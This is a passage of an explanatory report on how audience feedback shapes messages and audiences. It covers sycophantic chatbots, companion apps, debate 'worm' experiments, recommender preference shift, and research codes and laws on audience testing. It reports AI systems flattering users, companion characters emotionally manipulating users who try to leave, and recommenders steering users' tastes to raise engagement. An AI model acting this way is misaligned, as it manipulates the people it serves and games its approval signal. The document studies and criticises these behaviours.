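The 98-and-2 example assumes that most people dislike flattery. That may be true when a chatbot praises drug use, but milder flattery is popular. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version took their side and the other disapproved of what they had done. People who used the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher and were more inclined to use it again.

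Because the other chatbot disapproved, some of the difference may come from its criticism. Some participants may also have been right about their conflict. In two companion experiments, participants imagined themselves as someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Flattery had larger effects in the same direction, and it worked about equally well whether participants thought the advice came from a person or an AI.

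*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison and followed people for longer. The study assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing did not differ.

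The effect on satisfaction was small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics where flattery was likely to do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Their results still suggest that a chatbot can make people feel understood without improving their lives.

In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. A developer who gave everyone the most popular style would therefore choose flattery, so averaging people's preferences would not protect anyone from it. Letting people choose would at least give the other 45.4 per cent a style they preferred.

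Neither team found the effects concentrated in an obviously vulnerable group. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether they were concentrated in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI. A company that protected only the users it had identified as vulnerable might therefore prevent some of the worst cases, but it would miss much of the effect of mild flattery.

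### Companion products

Companies that make companion apps have a strong commercial reason to keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an audit in which five of six major apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. The characters made users feel guilty, hinted that users would miss out on something, or role-played holding them back. These messages significantly increased engagement, so a company that optimized for time spent would have reason to keep them. The audit does not establish whether designers wrote these tactics or training produced them.

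The review also describes a trial suggesting that AI companions are less addictive than critics fear. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people who choose a companion may respond differently from people who are assigned one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people who had made that choice. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later. People who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

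The associations were small. A user whose initial intensity was one standard deviation higher had later wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use. Later engagement, time with others and later wellbeing were all measured in the same survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were lonely or unhappy, rather than becoming unhappy because they used it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. It found no evidence that using them this way weakened the link between a small social circle and lower wellbeing.

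The evidence for short-term relief is stronger. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises evidence that AI companions can ease loneliness in the moment and make people feel heard, which may matter a great deal to isolated people. It also cites evidence that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness. A rating collected straight after a conversation would capture the relief but not the later loneliness.

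### When personalization helps

Giving everyone the response that does best on average can also serve some people badly. Suppose 60 per cent of users approve of short answers with probability 0.9 and long ones with probability 0.4, and the other 40 per cent have the opposite preferences. Giving everyone short answers gets average approval of 0.70, while matching each person's preference gets 0.90. This switch to matching is harmless, and it raises approval 14 times as much as flattering the vulnerable 2 per cent did in the earlier example. A company could therefore introduce personalization for good reasons, see a large improvement and never notice the small part that came from exploitation.

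Several studies, including Jin and colleagues' work with user profiles, have found benefits from personalization. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The chatbot responded to the evidence each person found convincing, which a single broadcast could not have done.

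Personalizing a message does not always make it more effective. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which personalized messages outperformed generic ones, but also a study by Hackenburg and Margetts in which tailoring political messages to individuals added little. Exploiting a person's weaknesses may also be difficult in some settings, so results from simulated therapy may not apply to political persuasion.

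*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each person wants, but accepts that the same knowledge could help a system manipulate that person. For example, a chatbot that knows someone is trying to stop drinking could leave wine out of a recipe or agree that one glass won't hurt, and either reply might earn a thumbs-up.

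Replies can also earn approval without being harmful. In Eshuijs and colleagues' therapy and advice settings, simulated users gave higher ratings to replies that asked them questions and lower ratings to replies that urged caution or suggested seeing a professional. A model trained on those ratings could learn to ask more questions and warn less. A developer could find out which changes a model has learned by sending it pairs of messages that differ only in the user's vulnerability, as Jiang and colleagues did, and comparing the advice.

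## How measurement changes the audience

In a commercial dial session, usually only the client behind the one-way mirror sees the trace as it forms. Broadcasters have also shown this kind of trace on television during election debates, where Australian and British viewers know it as the "worm". It rises when a small panel of undecided voters likes what a candidate is saying and falls when the panel doesn't. Schechner reports in *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone* that 25 people in Columbus, Ohio, produced the trace that about 9.2 million CNN viewers saw during a presidential debate in October 2008. The panel's reaction became part of what this much larger audience was reacting to.

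### Experiments with rigged lines

Several teams have tested whether the line sways viewers by showing them a false one. For *Social Influence on Political Judgments* (2007), Fein, Goethals and Kugler played students excerpts from a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Each student had a dial and believed that the line on the screen was the group's average, but the researchers had programmed it in advance. According to Mitchell, students who saw a line favouring Reagan rated his performance more than 15 points above Mondale's, while those who saw one favouring Mondale rated it more than 20 points below. The swing between the two groups was about 36 points.

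In *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) doubted that this result would carry over to ordinary viewers. The debate was old, and the students couldn't vote for either man. Using a dial may also have encouraged them to compare their own movements with the line.

Davis and colleagues therefore ran an experiment during the last British leaders' debate before the 2010 general election. They told 150 students that they were testing memory, divided them at random between two lecture theatres, and showed both groups the live broadcast with a worm on top. Davis steered the line from his office, moving it plausibly as the candidates spoke, and software altered his movements for each room. In one room, the line climbed 25 per cent more steeply and fell 25 per cent less steeply when the prime minister, Gordon Brown, was speaking, and did the reverse for his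 rivals. In the other room, it favoured the Liberal Democrat leader, Nick Clegg, in the same way. The line was therefore biased against the Conservative leader, David Cameron, in both rooms.

| Who won the debate? | Brown | Clegg | Cameron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm favoured Brown | 47% | 35% | 13% |
| Worm favoured Clegg | 9% | 79% | 4% |

Only 13 per cent of the students felt sure that someone had manipulated the worm, and the worm influenced even those who said they disagreed with it. The share with no preferred prime minister fell from just over a third before the debate to 10 per cent afterwards, and most of those who had made up their minds had moved in the worm's direction. Still, students' preference before the debate was the best predictor of whom they named as the winner.

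Each version of the line ran in only one room, so the students may also have influenced one another. *The Unbearable Lightness of Debating* (Kugler and Goethals, 2008) reports that the reactions of people watching together markedly affect how they judge a debate. A few early groans at Brown could have spread through one theatre, but that probably can't explain a gap as large as 35 against 79 per cent. The claim that the worm changed voting intentions is weaker, because it rests on students saying that the debate would influence their vote, which doesn't show what the worm contributed. The researchers also had to reveal the deception straight afterwards, so they couldn't test whether the effect lasted until election day.

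A talent-show experiment suggests that the line may influence viewers mainly by lowering their opinion of a performance. James Weaver and colleagues showed 253 college students clips from the German version of *Pop Idol* with a positive, neutral or negative line. Students who saw the negative line rated the performances lower and enjoyed them less, but the positive line made no difference compared with the neutral one. The British experiment can't show whether this is also true in politics, because each of its lines raised one candidate and lowered the others. Davis and colleagues did ask 61 other students the next day who had won, and their answers were spread much more evenly. But those students had watched elsewhere and had a day to hear the commentary before they answered.

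For her 2010 doctoral thesis, which Mitchell considers the most comprehensive study of the subject, Barbara Wolf showed 100 Germans a recorded debate between two Austrian politicians with invented audience-reaction lines on the screen. The lines changed the viewers' idea of what the public thought more than their own view of who had won. Wolf also found a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message long after forgetting its source. A viewer could therefore remember that a candidate did well but forget that the judgment came from a couple of dozen strangers with dials.

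The people holding the dials may be influenced too. *Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response* (Stewart, Eubanks and colleagues, 2018) reports on 34 Texans who rated the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They liked the speaker more when the hall applauded or cheered, but not when it laughed. This is only a correlation, and a good line may cause both the applause and the liking. But Fein and colleagues found that viewers thought little of Reagan's famous one-liners when they couldn't hear the studio audience's response. If applause influences a panel's ratings, and the line showing those ratings influences viewers at home, a few hundred people in a hall could influence millions without their noticing.

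### The case for showing the line

Schill and Kirk, who ran CNN's panels, called the display "just one more piece of information for viewers to consider". Kirk told Schechner that the team had discussed whether the line might sway people but decided it was more likely to keep them engaged and start conversations. She also argued, according to SMU, that ordinary debate coverage concentrates on one-liners and conflict, while the dials show what divides people. The results gave her some support, since viewers could see that panelists often turned their dials up for specific plans and down for attacks and obvious catchphrases.

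Schill and Kirk dismissed the early experiments because students watching an old debate or a talent show have little at stake, so they may rely on the graph instead of following the argument. Davis and colleagues answered the objection to the material by using a live debate in an election in which their participants could vote. Mitchell thinks they also answered the objection to using students, and describes their participants as members of the general population, but all of them were students at one university. Mitchell says Wolf did use the general population, but she showed them a recording of foreign politicians. None of the four experiments tested a cross-section of voters during a live debate in their own country.

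The line also contains little information when the panel is small. The British channel ITV used a panel of 20 in 2010. If the public were evenly divided over who was winning, a randomly chosen panel of that size would still split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about one time in four. Viewers should therefore give the line little weight, yet in the British experiment even those who said they disagreed with it shifted toward it. They may have been unable to discount its influence because they had not noticed it.

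Viewers also learn less from the line than a client would. The American Prospect pointed out that they see the raw trace during the debate without the follow-up questions that are the main purpose of an ordinary dial test. They can't tell whether a dip means the panel disliked the policy or the candidate's manner.

### The Australian dispute of 2007

Australian politicians took the worm seriously enough to fight over it. On 21 October 2007 the prime minister, John Howard, debated the Labor leader, Kevin Rudd, at Parliament House in Canberra. Howard had done badly against the worm in earlier debates and argued that it trivialised politics, according to BBC News' *Australian row over TV 'worm'* (2007). His Liberal Party did not want a worm in this debate, but Channel Nine used one anyway, based on 90 uncommitted voters. Twenty-five minutes in, Nine lost the feed supplied by the host, the National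 Press Club. It switched to pictures from the public broadcaster, the ABC, lost those too, and moved to Sky News, with the worm still on the screen.

Nine's head of news, John Westacott, accused the Press Club and the ABC of doing the Liberals' bidding. In Knox's *Who Killed Channel Nine's Feed?* (2007), the club's vice-president, Glenn Milne, replies that Nine had broken an agreement with the political parties. Westacott insisted that Nine had never agreed to any conditions. Oneindia's *Howard denies killing election ''worm''* (2007) reports that Howard said the club had made the decision and referred questions to it. But Crikey reported that Nine itself was saying the Liberals' director had expressly opposed cutting the broadcast, so it remains unclear whether any politician asked for the cut.

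The club also said that Nine could have used the worm on a delayed feed. A delay might have kept the line out of the live event, but viewers of the delayed broadcast would still have seen it and been just as open to its influence.

Nine's panel named Rudd the winner by 65 per cent to 29. Stephen Loosley, a former Labor Party president, wrote in the NZ Herald that about 1.44 million people watched on Nine and 909,000 on the ABC, and that Labor's poll lead of at least 10 to 12 points had not changed in months. The worm therefore had no visible effect on the national contest, although polls with ordinary margins of error could have missed a small effect among Nine's viewers.

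Broadcasters had a commercial reason to keep the line. Mitchell reports that CNN believed its dials had raised its debate ratings. In Australia's 2010 debate, the ABC showed no worm and drew a smaller audience than either of the two commercial channels that did, according to The Conversation's *Election 2013 media panel*. But the ABC might have come third even with a worm.

### Learning from reactions the system caused

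With the worm, one group's reactions influence another group. A recommender system, which chooses the videos, articles or products each person sees, can also influence the reactions it will learn from next. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

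A chatbot's average approval can rise simply because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose a chatbot has 100 equally active users. Half like its chatty style and approve of 90 per cent of its replies, and the other half approve of 50 per cent. Average approval is 70 per cent. If 30 people in the second half leave, it rises to 79 per cent, although neither the chatbot nor anyone's tastes have changed. The radio serial's average approval could have risen in the same way if older listeners left after it got younger characters.

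The other way is to change what a person wants, which researchers call preference shift. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe it mathematically. Let u_t be a list of numbers for a user's tastes at step t, and x_t a matching list for the item the user picks. Then:

total engagement = Σ u_t · x_t

The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and Σ adds up the steps. The user's next tastes, u_(t+1), depend partly on what the system just showed. The system can therefore raise the total by finding items that suit the user or by moving the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

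A two-step example shows when the second method is worth using. Suppose someone clicks on a cooking video with probability 0.6 and a political one with probability 0.5. Showing them a political video raises the probability that they click on a political video at the next step to 0.8, while showing them a cooking video changes neither probability.

| What the system shows | Step 1 | Step 2 | Expected clicks | Expected clicks by original tastes |
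|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking twice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Politics twice | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

A system that maximises only the next click will show cooking both times, while one that maximises clicks over both steps will show politics, losing 0.1 clicks at first to gain 0.2 later. That plan is worse by the person's original tastes. The person may still be glad to have become interested in politics, but the system would show politics whether or not they were.

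Training the system to consider only the next click isn't enough to rule this out. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site where, by design, showing people a type of article increased their interest in it. They trained 20 recommenders to predict the next click and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, probably partly because it rewarded recommenders for the later effects of their earlier choices. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever chatbot does best with its users could reward chatbots in the same way.

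The team tried to remove that pressure by rotating recommenders between groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating the shift before release. They train a model on past behaviour to predict how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender, then compare the prediction with a baseline, such as the users' original tastes or the tastes they would develop if the feed were random. In the two-step example, adding the last two columns gives 2.4 for cooking and 2.3 for politics, so a system trained on that sum would show cooking.

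They tested the idea on simulated users with three recommenders. The first considered only the immediate response and the second planned ahead. The third also planned ahead, but its reward included both baselines.

| Engagement measured by | Immediate response | Planning ahead | Planning ahead with baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
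| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead produced the most engagement, but with items that the users would originally have found worthless on average. The third system was trained on the two baselines and, unsurprisingly, did far better on them. Its engagement was 30 per cent lower than the second system's. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company might disagree.

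The researchers designed the simulation so that steering users would be rewarded, so these figures don't measure how often real systems steer people. The baselines are also debatable. A random feed influences people too, and penalising every departure from a baseline would discourage a music service from introducing someone to opera.

### What field studies have found

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable preference shift occurs in practice. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, have since studied one feedback loop in a large randomized experiment. A short-video platform wanted people to use it less at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Among users randomly assigned to the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall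 use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender's estimates of some users' interest in celebrities had been too low. It had rarely shown them celebrity videos, so it had few reactions with which to correct the estimates. The campaign supplied those reactions, and the recommender then offered more celebrity content. On this account, the recommender detected an existing interest rather than creating one.

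That is plausible, but viewing records can't easily separate the two. Someone who watches more celebrity clips afterwards may have always wanted them or may have acquired the taste during the campaign. Either way, the campaign failed at its purpose, but a platform that judged it by the number of viewers could have called it a success.

Chatbots can also change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 944 people in the final analysis. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then were randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had preferred AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had preferred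 it at first.

The team also studied 981 people who talked to a chatbot for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that the 981-person study had no control group, so changes in loneliness and socialising may have reflected wider trends. This is less of a problem when comparing personal conversations with others, because a wider trend should have affected both. But people who confide in a chatbot may already have been growing to like it.

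Some of the shift towards AI may be ordinary learning. Before their conversations, participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments expected a person to be more supportive than AI, but also more judgmental. A good five-minute conversation with a chatbot could correct the first belief without changing what people want from a conversation. Either way, if users become more favourable to AI, their ratings may rise even when the model has not improved, so a developer comparing this year's ratings with last year's could mistake a change in users for an improvement in the model.

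An A/B test avoids that error by comparing two versions at the same time, but it can still miss part of the loop. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that a company usually gives the new version to a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. The old version still shapes most users' behaviour, what becomes popular and what creators find worth making, all of which feeds into the training data. The test therefore measures how the new version performs with an audience that the old one has shaped. For example, a recommender that favours long tutorials may do poorly in a test because creators are still making short clips for the old system. If the company released it to everyone, creators might make more tutorials and users might come to prefer them.

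## Which rules audience testers adopted and which they did not

In 2008, 25 volunteers in Ohio turned the dials that produced the line CNN showed to 9.2 million people, who had not volunteered for a test. Researchers have written detailed rules to protect such volunteers, and others to protect the clients who pay for tests, but very few to protect the people who later see the speech, advertisement or programme. Legislators and broadcasting regulators provide most of the protection those people have, and it covers only a few techniques and products.

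### What researchers owe participants

The main international rulebook is the ICC/ESOMAR code, which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) publishes with ESOMAR, a worldwide association of researchers. It dates from 1948 and has been a joint code since 1977, according to Daily Research News' *ESOMAR Code Gets Major Overhaul* (2025). The 2025 revision is the fifth edition. The ICC's *Marketing and advertising* reports that more than 60 associations in over 50 countries endorse the code. Members of ESOMAR and of other associations that adopt the code must follow it.

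Six of the 13 articles in the current ICC/ESOMAR code (2025) concern the people whose data researchers use. Researchers must identify themselves, describe the general purpose of the study accurately, and let people refuse or withdraw. They need a parent's or guardian's consent to study children aged 12 or under. They may not pass anyone's personal data to a client unless that person has agreed to the transfer and its purpose. They must also prevent clients from identifying anyone from a small sample. For example, if a dial-testing group of 30 includes only one farmer, a trace labelled "farmers" shows that person's every reaction.

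The code also requires researchers to get consent when they record behaviour passively, without people noticing. If they can't get consent, they need a legal basis and must remove identifying details as soon as they can. The Mexican candidate's digital sign, which filmed passers-by and classified their expressions, would have been hard to defend by that standard. But a campaign's technology supplier may not belong to any association that could discipline it.

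Another rule separates research from selling. The code defines non-research activity as direct action towards someone whose data a researcher has collected, "with the intent to change the attitudes, opinions or actions of that individual". Researchers must disclose any such activity before they start and get separate consent for it. A company that asks people about shampoo for a study can't use their answers to sell them shampoo unless they agree, but it can use those answers to design an advertisement for everyone else.

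Testers could accept this rule because the panel and the audience were usually different people, whereas a reaction-trained chatbot's users are often both. If a researcher bound by the code recorded a user's reactions and adjusted the replies to change what that user did, the adjustment would count as non-research activity and need separate consent. Most AI developers are not bound by the code, but its definition clearly distinguishes studying people from trying to change their behavior.

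### Television Preview

The recruiting pitch of Television Preview, an American company, was hard to reconcile with the duty to be honest about a study's purpose. The company sent people free tickets to screenings, usually in hotel conference rooms, and told them that their opinions would influence what appeared on television. But the shows were years old, including *City*, a comedy that began and ended in 1990. The company actually wanted reactions to the commercials between them.

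Viewers also picked products they would like to win in a prize draw, and those choices were part of the research. In the usual version of this method, researchers ask for the choice before and after the screening, then calculate:

persuasion score = share choosing the brand afterwards − share choosing it before

If 12 per cent of viewers pick a detergent beforehand and 17 per cent pick it afterwards, its commercial scores 5 points. Testers deceived viewers because those who knew that the detergent commercial was under test might have picked the brand to be helpful, or avoided it to show that advertising didn't work on them.

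The current code allows researchers to delay explaining a study if its method prevents them from doing so at the start, but they must explain it at the earliest opportunity. An honest explanation at the end of the evening might have met that condition, although it would not have made the invitation accurate. Instead, many participants went home and got a call a few days later with more questions. A research association could have investigated if the company or its parent was a member, but no public sanction appears to have followed.

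Milder omissions were common. In the 1970s the Australian firm McNair Anderson wrote to households to recruit them for a radio survey, telling them that the results would help to improve programmes. Jonathan Levy, an economist at the US Federal Communications Commission, points out in his preface to *Rating the Audience* by Balnaves, O'Regan and Goldsmith (2011) that the letter didn't mention advertisers, who were among the main users of the results. Nothing in the letter was false, but a household that disliked advertising might have wanted to know that advertisers would use its answers.

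### What clients can check

Clients have stronger rights than participants to find out how a study works. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, researchers must give clients enough technical detail to judge whether the results are valid, separate findings from interpretation, and disclose known biases and any use of AI or synthetic data. Clients can also arrange independent checks. A client using these rights could learn that a winning advertisement was the best of twenty tested, and ask for a new test.

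Clients in American broadcasting also check ratings jointly through the Media Rating Council, whose members include broadcasters and advertising agencies. The council accredits audience measurement services, though a service can operate without its approval. Levy's preface describes a dispute that began when the ratings company Arbitron replaced listeners' diaries with a portable meter. Measured audiences for many stations serving Black and Hispanic listeners fell significantly. Station owners and a public interest group blamed the samples, which were smaller than before and included too few households with only mobile phones.

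The FCC opened an inquiry in May 2009. Arbitron agreed to improve its samples before the FCC proposed any action. A senior member of Congress mediated the negotiations, which ended in April 2010. Listeners stood to gain because their stations could have lost advertising, and eventually programmes, if their audiences were undercounted. They were fortunate that station owners also wanted better samples and had the money to argue for them.

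Buyers of neuromarketing had more difficulty because each vendor kept its methods secret. In 2010 and 2011 the Advertising Research Foundation, an American industry body, had eight vendors test the same commercials and asked independent scientists to review their work. The reviewers thought the methods could add something but had trouble assessing analyses that vendors treated as trade secrets. Duane Varan and colleagues reported in 2015 that vendors' measures of advertising effectiveness shared "no common truth". The foundation also supported the larger comparison by Venkatraman and colleagues.

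The foundation's review gave advertisers serious protection because it compared methods on the same material and then compared their results with sales. But the foundation doesn't license vendors, and a company can sell brain measurements without taking part in such a review.

The Neuromarketing Science and Business Association, the industry's association, wrote a code of ethics soon after its founding in 2012. Members promise not to exaggerate their findings beyond what science accepts, and to explain their equipment to participants in plain language. The code also asks anyone with concerns about a publicly known project to raise them with the association before sharing them widely. That clause protects the industry's reputation more than it protects clients or participants. The association can expel a member, but the company could keep selling its services. No prominent expulsion for exaggerated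 claims has come to light.

### Censuring Frank Luntz

The best-documented enforcement case concerns the Contract with America, the Republican manifesto of 1994. Luntz told reporters that at least 60 per cent of the public favoured each part of it. A member of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) complained, and the association began an inquiry in January 1996. AAPOR (1997) announced that Luntz had ignored its requests for about a year, then supplied some details but refused to let it publish them. It found that he had broken its code, which requires researchers who publicise a result to disclose their question wording and other basic facts about the method.

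AAPOR could do little beyond making that announcement. Luntz wasn't a member, so it couldn't expel him, and it had no authority to fine him or stop him polling. He later said in Salon's *Why should we trust this man?* (2000) that he had made money from the incident, because clients admired his willingness to protect their secrets. Critics of the reprimand noted that AAPOR's members were mainly academics and commercial researchers, so political clients had little reason to defer to it.

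Luntz defended himself by comparing a pollster to a lawyer. He asked why, if eight of ten questions favoured the client, a pollster should release the other two. The current ICC/ESOMAR code forbids this for published findings, requiring researchers and clients to avoid "undue selectivity". Diane Colasanto, AAPOR's president at the time of the ruling, accepted that clients need confidentiality but said it no longer applied once a pollster made results public. Her argument is better, because a court hears from both sides' lawyers, whereas a newspaper reader had only Luntz's figure and no way to check it.

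In 2000, the National Council on Public Polls, an association of polling organisations, also censured Luntz, for allegedly misrepresenting focus groups on the cable channel MSNBC during that year's Republican convention. Media Matters' *Noting Huckabee-Paul debate disagreement on Iraq* (2007) quotes a Washington Post report of the decision. Like AAPOR, the council could embarrass a pollster but not keep him off television.

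In September 2004 Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that often criticised Luntz, objected to MSNBC's plan to use him for a presidential debate. The network dropped him, according to Roll Call's *MSNBC Cans Luntz* (2004). Gaines (2004), an MSNBC vice-president, told the group by email that the channel would use no focus groups in its debate coverage and that a press release announcing Luntz had gone out in error. Farsetta, writing for PR Watch, quotes a spokesperson who denied that Luntz's past work or politics had influenced the decision. Luntz blamed political pressure.

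Luntz returned to MSNBC on 22 October, about three weeks later. According to Media Matters' *MSNBC identified guest Luntz as a “Republican pollster”*, the presenters told viewers about his party ties this time, which they had repeatedly failed to do before. Media Matters still thought his studies of swing voters were skewed towards George W. Bush.

AAPOR's standards chairman told Salon that the association received only one or two complaints a year and that few went as far as the one against Luntz. A later case shows how narrow its inquiries are. After polls failed to predict Hillary Clinton's win in the 2008 New Hampshire primary, AAPOR asked 21 organisations for details of their work. Daily Research News' *Strategic Vision in Breach of AAPOR Code* (2009) reports that the polling firm Strategic Vision repeatedly refused to supply enough information. When it announced the breach, AAPOR stressed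 that it had looked only at disclosure, not at the accuracy of the polls or the quality of the firm's work.

In 2014 the association added an incentive, the Transparency Initiative, which publicly recognises organisations that promise to disclose their methods routinely. Recognition may work better than censure for firms that want a good name among journalists, but it offers less to a consultant whose clients prefer secrecy.

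All these actions concerned findings that someone had made public. Luntz got into trouble in 1997 because he had quoted a percentage. If he had used the same research only to choose the manifesto's words, there would have been no figure for him to justify or for AAPOR to investigate. In most dial testing, the client keeps the results and the public hears only the winning wording.

### What political consultants promise voters

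Members of the American Association of Political Consultants pledge to avoid false or misleading attacks on opponents, to document their criticisms accurately, and not to appeal to voters through racism, sexism or religious intolerance. This pledge is an exception to the general pattern because it protects the people who receive the message.

The pledge deals mainly with attacks on opponents, so it might not cover a misleading description of a policy. An example is "government takeover", a phrase used for a health bill, which PolitiFact named its Lie of the Year for 2010. The pledge also doesn't require anyone to find out what voters understood.

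The association can criticise or expel a member, but consultants need no licence, so an expelled member can keep working. There is no well-known case in which it expelled someone over a message that had tested well. The members who would judge a complaint also have a conflict of interest, because they may compete with the accused or use similar tactics.

### The complaint about Doritos

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal powers to act against deceptive or unfair practices in commercial advertising. NPLAN (2011), a legal network concerned with childhood obesity, explains that the FTC often acts after complaints from the public. In October 2011 four groups asked the FTC to investigate PepsiCo and its subsidiary Frito-Lay over the marketing of Doritos to teenagers.

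The Center for Digital Democracy's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2011) describes two online horror games that promoted Doritos but barely mentioned the brand. In Hotel 626, a webcam photographed players without warning, and their picture later appeared in a killer's lair. In Asylum 626, players had to buy a specially marked bag of Doritos to reach the ending. The advertising agency said Hotel 626 helped sell more than two million bags in three weeks. The agency also promoted the game with a fake documentary in which a supposed Swedish institute tested on teenagers how frightening it was. Frito-Lay maintained that Hotel 626 was for people aged 18 and over, although the agency had repeatedly described its audience as teenagers.

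The complaint mentions neuromarketing only in a summary of NPLAN's companion report, which defines it as using neuroscience to design marketing that triggers "subconscious, emotional arousal". The groups' legal argument was that Frito-Lay had disguised advertisements as entertainment and misled teenagers about its use of their personal data. They also objected to messages the games posted from players' social media accounts, which looked like personal recommendations from friends.

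The choice of grounds follows from the law on deception. The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable members of its intended audience on a point that matters to their decisions. How the company designed the advertisement makes no difference, so the test gives the same result for two identical commercials even if only one was developed with brain scans.

The law on unfairness looks more promising, because it covers harm even without deception. But the FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. To blame the injury on testing, the FTC would need to know what effect the advertisement would have had without the test. Usually only the company could supply an untested version for comparison.

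The FTC could have investigated and ordered changes, but no public case against Frito-Lay appears to have followed. In 2012 the FTC published a wider study, which found that companies had spent $1.79 billion on marketing food to children and teenagers in 2009, 19.5 per cent less than in 2006. In *New FTC Report on Food Marketing*, the Center for Digital Democracy complained that a report was not enough and asked the FTC to bring the parties together to write rules for fair digital marketing to young people. It named neuromarketing among the techniques it considered unsuitable.

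### Laws on brain measurement

France went further than any research code. A 2011 bioethics law limited brain imaging to medicine, scientific research and expert evidence in court, which excluded commercial use. The law also requires written consent. A 2021 amendment replaced "brain imaging" with the recording of brain activity, which covers EEG more clearly. It also excluded functional brain imaging from court evidence. The restriction is still in force.

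The rule doesn't cover all of neuromarketing. A French agency can still use eye tracking, facial coding or skin conductance. It is unclear whether the exception for scientific research covers a university study that a company pays for. A company could also have its scans done in another country and show the resulting advertisement in France.

American states have mostly treated brain data as a privacy matter. At least four have laws in force:

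| State | In force since | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Companies need consent to process neural data, if they use or intend to use it to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | People can ask a company to delete neural data and, in some cases, to limit its use |
| Montana | October 2025 | Companies need consent to collect and use neurotechnology data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Companies need consent to process data measured from the central nervous system |

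The definitions affect which audience tests these laws cover. Colorado's law may not cover a neuromarketer who only wants a group average, because of its condition about identification. California's law covers the peripheral nervous system as well as the brain, so it may cover skin conductance, whereas Connecticut's probably does not. California also excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data. These laws would offer little or no protection to the audience of an advertisement designed with predicted brain responses.

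Courts have tested such rights at least once. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. The ruling gave Girardi control over his own recording, but it did not address how a company might use knowledge gained from such recordings on other people.

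The broadest statement is a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025 by the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Under it, governments should protect neural data and, beyond privacy, guard against manipulative uses, including commercial ones. The recommendation isn't binding, so governments have to pass their own laws before anyone can enforce it against an advertiser.

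### Rules about the finished message

Broadcasters have accepted one firm limit on technique, a ban on subliminal messages. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales at a cinema by flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen too briefly for people to notice. He later admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything, but by then American broadcasters had banned such messages in their own code. In 1974 the FCC declared subliminal techniques contrary to the public interest. European Union law bans them in television advertising. British law is broader and forbids broadcasters from influencing people's minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred".

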